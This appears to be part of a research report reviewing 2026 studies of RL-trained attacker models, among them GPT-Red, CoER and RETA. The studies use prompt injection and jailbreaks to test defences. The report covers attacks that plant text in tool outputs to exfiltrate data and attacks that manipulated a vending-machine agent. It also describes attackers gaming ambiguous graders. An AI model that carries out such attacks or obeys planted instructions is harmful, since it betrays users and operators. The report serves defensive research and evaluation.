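In July 2026, OpenAI described a later attacker in much more detail. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-5.5 to attack a varied group of other models while those models learned to defend themselves. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

In each round, the software picks a task, a defending model and a malicious goal, such as sending private data to an outsider. It pauses the defender at one point and lets the attacker change a single tool response or a few unprotected files. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content. It tests draft attacks on the defender, often seeing how probable each word of the defender's reply was, and then submits one. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward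 if the defender carries out the malicious goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.

Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but in this report's terms it is grey-box, because the attacker can run the victim on inputs of its choice. This access is valuable to an attacker. In one test, an attacker with no special training did better by revising a draft after each reply than by making the same number of independent attempts.

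OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter announcement, compares the attacker with people who took part in a public prompt-injection contest. On a copy of the contest, with GPT-5.1 as the victim, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the people in 13%. Training explains only part of this gap, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it had to write one attack without practice, and did considerably better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

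GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on the test.

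| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attempts on the copy of the contest | under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row is the hardest test, because GPT-5.6 had trained only on the weaker half of the collected attacks. Some of its apparent failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say noise and ambiguity in the tests sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

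GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. In the contest test, GPT-Red could revise its drafts against GPT-5.6 but had never trained against it. The low success rates therefore don't show how GPT-5.6 would do against a newly trained attacker. In Go, new attackers defeated versions of KataGo that had learned to beat earlier attackers.

### Paying for each turn or for the outcome

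When an attack takes several turns, the designer has to decide which turns deserve credit. Suppose a conversation has three turns and only the victim's last reply is harmful. The table shows three ways to reward the attacker. The third uses a network that estimates the attacker's chance of success, here 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after the first turn and 0.5 after the second.

| Reward for each turn | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
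|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the reply to that turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the estimated chance of success | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Scoring each reply gives the attacker quick feedback, but the first turn gets no reward even though it made the third one work. An attacker trained only on this reward would be a one-step attacker, and in the earlier two-step example it would have no reason to divert the victim to state B. Rewarding every turn for the outcome gives credit for preparation, but it also rewards the second turn, which reduced the attacker's chances. The third method separates the helpful first turn from the harmful second one if its estimates are good.

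*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, scores each reply separately and adds a second score for the attacker's messages. In longer conversations, the second score covers the whole series of messages and how well it builds up. This score can reward preparation, but it depends on whether the judge rates the messages as good preparation, not on whether they led to success.

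Their training method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same goal and compares them. An attempt with score $r$ changes the attacker in proportion to

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If one attempt out of four scores 1 and the others 0, the successful one gets 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the successful messages more likely. If all four fail, there is nothing to compare and the attacker learns nothing from that score. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained their attackers on single turns first, and then continued with conversations of up to five turns.

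The next table shows how often the attackers got harmful replies from GPT-4.1. The test goals came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The attackers had trained on other goals from AdvBench but on none from HarmBench. The 7B and 14B attackers are versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with about 7 and 14 billion weights.

| Attacker | Turns | AdvBench, before training | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before training | HarmBench, after |
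|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 15.8% | 72.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| 7B | up to 5 | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| 14B | 1 | 23.3% | 79.1% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 14B | up to 5 | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |

Training helped more than extra turns in most of these comparisons. For the larger attacker, four more turns added 27 to 36 points before training but only 11 or 12 afterwards, so training had taught it to do in one message much of what had previously taken several. The smaller attacker gained more from extra turns after training than before.

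### When further turns matter

Five turns give the attacker five chances to get a harmful reply, so higher success over five turns doesn't prove that the early turns prepared the later ones. A fairer comparison would let the single-turn attacker start five separate conversations. The multi-turn attackers had also trained for longer, since they started from the finished single-turn attackers.

Another way to test for preparation is to stop the attacker from reacting. SEMA, an earlier method, writes all its turns without seeing the victim's replies. With the 14B model, it succeeded on 92.5% of AdvBench goals, slightly more than Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, which reads each reply. On HarmBench, SEMA succeeded on 84.5% of goals and the attacker that reads replies succeeded on 91.0%. The attacker that reads replies also did better on HarmBench against three other victims, by 9 to 10.5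 percentage points. Reacting may therefore help most with unfamiliar goals, although the two methods differ in other ways.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested this more directly with an attacker that can plant several texts while an agent carries out one task. The attacker sees the agent's public actions between injections and is rewarded based on the final outcome. With three injections, it succeeded in 38.8% of 1,187 cases when it had full information, 36.8% when it lacked only the agent's latest behaviour, and 29.6% when it saw neither the agent's actions nor its own earlier attempts. The two-point gap between the first two results is small enough to be chance, so most of the benefit of full information seems to come from knowing about the task and the earlier attempts, and little from reacting to the agent's newest actions.

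In *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), attackers trained by talking to a tool-using agent tended to settle on short, instruction-like messages instead of gradual persuasion, and the best attack often depended on a single message.

The general condition for one-step attacks predicts this. A single long message can contain most of what several short ones could, so an attacker who may write freely has less need to spread an attack over time than one who can only slightly alter a robot's sensor readings. Further turns should matter when the first message can't complete the attack, for example because the attacker needs information that only the victim's replies reveal, or because an opening appears only after the victim has changed something with its tools. A limit on message length would also make preparation more valuable, as would a memory that carries text between sessions.

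Tests rarely cover attacks that span several turns or tasks. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, and most injection benchmarks end after a single task. An agent that withstands one planted text may still be vulnerable to several that it reads over a week.

### One successful attack, many times over

Once a trained attacker has found a method that works, training does little to make it find another. OpenAI noticed this before it built the Atlas attacker. Its 2024 paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* observes that earlier methods had produced varied attacks or effective ones but rarely both. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated attackers often repeated known strategies or found new ones that didn't work.

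Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers still settled on a narrow set of approaches as training went on. Two published remedies did not solve this. They keep the attacker's choice of individual words more random, but an attacker can vary its wording and still repeat the same idea.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues tried to train one attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, April 2026). For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, suggested approaches and produced a marking scheme for the judge. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, trained on about 36,000 prompts made from these. Training raised its average success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds.

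Those two gains aren't directly comparable, because a language-model judge scored the familiar goals and simple detection programs scored the new ones. For some new goals the success rate was zero because the automatically written prompts had drifted from the original goal, so the attacker was pursuing something the detection program didn't check for. There were also signs of real overfitting, with success on some new goals peaking earlier in training and then declining while results on the familiar goals kept improving. The success rate on new goals also depended on which attacker was chosen. Padmakumar and colleagues selected theirs by its results on familiar goals, and another of their attackers reached 38% on the new ones.

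The trained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs but made others collapse, producing very weak attackers.

Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by training GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. Against a single defender, its early versions often settled on one narrow class of attack. With many defenders, no single attack worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for its own weakness. To check this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, where many failed. Later versions of the self-play attacker also did better against almost every earlier defender, unlike KataGo's gift attacker, which couldn't beat an older network.

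A reward for variety can work if it compares strategies instead of words. In He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a language model first describes the strategy behind each new attack. The software then finds the most similar strategies in a collection of earlier ones, and a judge gives a score $s$ from 1 to 5 for how fully those explain the new attack. The attacker earns

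$$r_{\text{div}}=\frac{5-s}{4}$$

on top of its reward for succeeding. Repeating a familiar strategy earns 0, and an entirely new one earns 1. Successful new strategies join the collection every 50 training steps, so they stop earning the bonus.

This variety is meant to train a better defender. He and colleagues first trained an agent on attacks from an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker, which had no bonus and had concentrated on two patterns. The agent became better at resisting those patterns, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They then compared training with and without the bonus over five phases. The success rate of another unfamiliar family fell from 50% to 20% with the bonus and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The trends favour the bonus, but the final rates are only five points apart because the run with the bonus began with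 a much weaker defender.

### Agents trained against attackers that adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Several studies in 2026 responded by training the defender against attackers that adapt.

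Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender, ten steps at a time, using single-turn jailbreaks. The defender also trained on harmless requests, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Training against the stronger of two attackers cut the success rate of HarmBench's prompts from 18.8% to 4.7%. A collection of older jailbreaks, unlike those used in training, still worked 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%. The benchmarks all use fixed prompts, so they don't measure how well a new attacker would do.

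He and colleagues developed a defence, RETA, that trains an agent to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. The attacker can't change that request, however often it rewords a planted text. They then tested the trained agents against six attack methods, three of them based on reinforcement learning, which adjusted their attacks according to the results.

| Agent | Average success without a defence | Average success against RETA | Highest for any one method |
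|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

These gains held against attackers working on the defended agent, but the attackers were weak. He and colleagues tested them on 40 cases in which the undefended agent had already proved vulnerable, yet the six methods averaged success rates of only 32% and 14% without a defence. The sample is also so small that a method that fails on all 40 cases could still have a true success rate of about 7%. The Qwen agent completed almost as many of its users' tasks under attack as before, 55.8% compared with 57.5%, so it wasn't simply refusing to work.

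CoER, the defence that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, is more elaborate. Attacker and defender train together, each facing earlier versions of the other as well as the current one. At the end of a task, the defender receives

$$R_D=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it finished the task and the attack failed}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it did not finish and the attack failed}\\ -1 & \text{if the attack succeeded}\end{cases}$$

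so refusing to act is better than obeying the attacker but worse than doing the job. In a final stage, the trained attackers challenge two stronger language models, and the defender learns to imitate the runs in which those models stayed safe and completed the task.

Across 1,187 cases, an adapting attacker's average success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Training against the attacker had lowered the success rate only to 25.8%, and the final stage lowered it to 0.2%. A separate comparison shows how the stages combine, using the attacker's success rate against four agents that all imitated the same stronger models.

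| Agent before the final stage | Examples recorded under fixed attacks | Examples recorded under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training against attackers | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained together with an attacker | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Zhang and colleagues then froze the defended agent and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is the right kind of test, but the attacker started from a checkpoint that had trained alongside the defender, so it may have stayed close to strategies the defender had already faced in training. In Go, the starting point strongly affected which weakness an attacker found. An attacker that starts from scratch, or from a different language model, could succeed more often.

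Two other results suggest that 0.2% understates the risk. When four earlier attackers each made two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. Eight attempts with a 0.25% success rate could succeed in at most 2% of cases, so some of those attackers must have been stronger than the one that produced the 0.2% figure. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark, 14.1% of attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded against the defended agent, down from 37.4% without a defence. The tasks also differ, so the attacker may not be the only reason for the higher rate, but the defence clearly works less well outside its training conditions.

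In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. They hadn't trained the defences against adapting attackers. One defence teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not an attack is present. The other makes the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer the same in both cases.

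On the model GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first defence and 29.6% against the second. The order reversed with newly trained attackers, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first defence and 37.0% against the second. Neither defence worked on the model Gemma-4-E4B. These tests used single texts without tools, so the numbers don't transfer to CoER or RETA. But the attackers succeeded against the undefended models almost every time, so their failures are more informative than those of the attackers that He and colleagues used.

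### Errors by the judge

A trained attacker is rewarded for any attack the judge accepts, including failed attacks accepted by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks. A tester who tries 100 useless attacks and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of recording a false success. Training makes this worse because the attacker learns to produce more attacks like the ones the judge wrongly accepted.

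This happened during GPT-Red's training. In one exercise, the defender had to avoid emojis and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won without getting the defender to do anything wrong. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

In jailbreak tests, an attacker can also supply the harmful content and ask the victim only to translate it. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks because the user learns nothing new. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly gave a score of zero to messages in which the attacker answered the harmful question instead of asking it. They also penalised defenders for switching to another alphabet, because the switch could cause the judge to miss a harmful answer.

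Using a different judge for the final test gives some protection. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both victim and judge when training their attackers, so the two could share blind spots, but the results reported above come from a separate classifier. Padmakumar and colleagues also changed judges between training and testing on new goals. Their detection programs look for fixed patterns, so they can miss a harmful reply in an unexpected form or count an unusual refusal as a success. When they used one of these programs as the reward for a single goal, the attacker more often learned to satisfy it with simple tricks.

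Checking the outcome of a tool call is more reliable than grading a conversation, because the checker can test, for example, whether a file was deleted. But small errors matter when success rates are very low. If 0.2% of attacks really succeed and the checker wrongly accepts another 1%, five out of six recorded successes are false. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the attack had failed.
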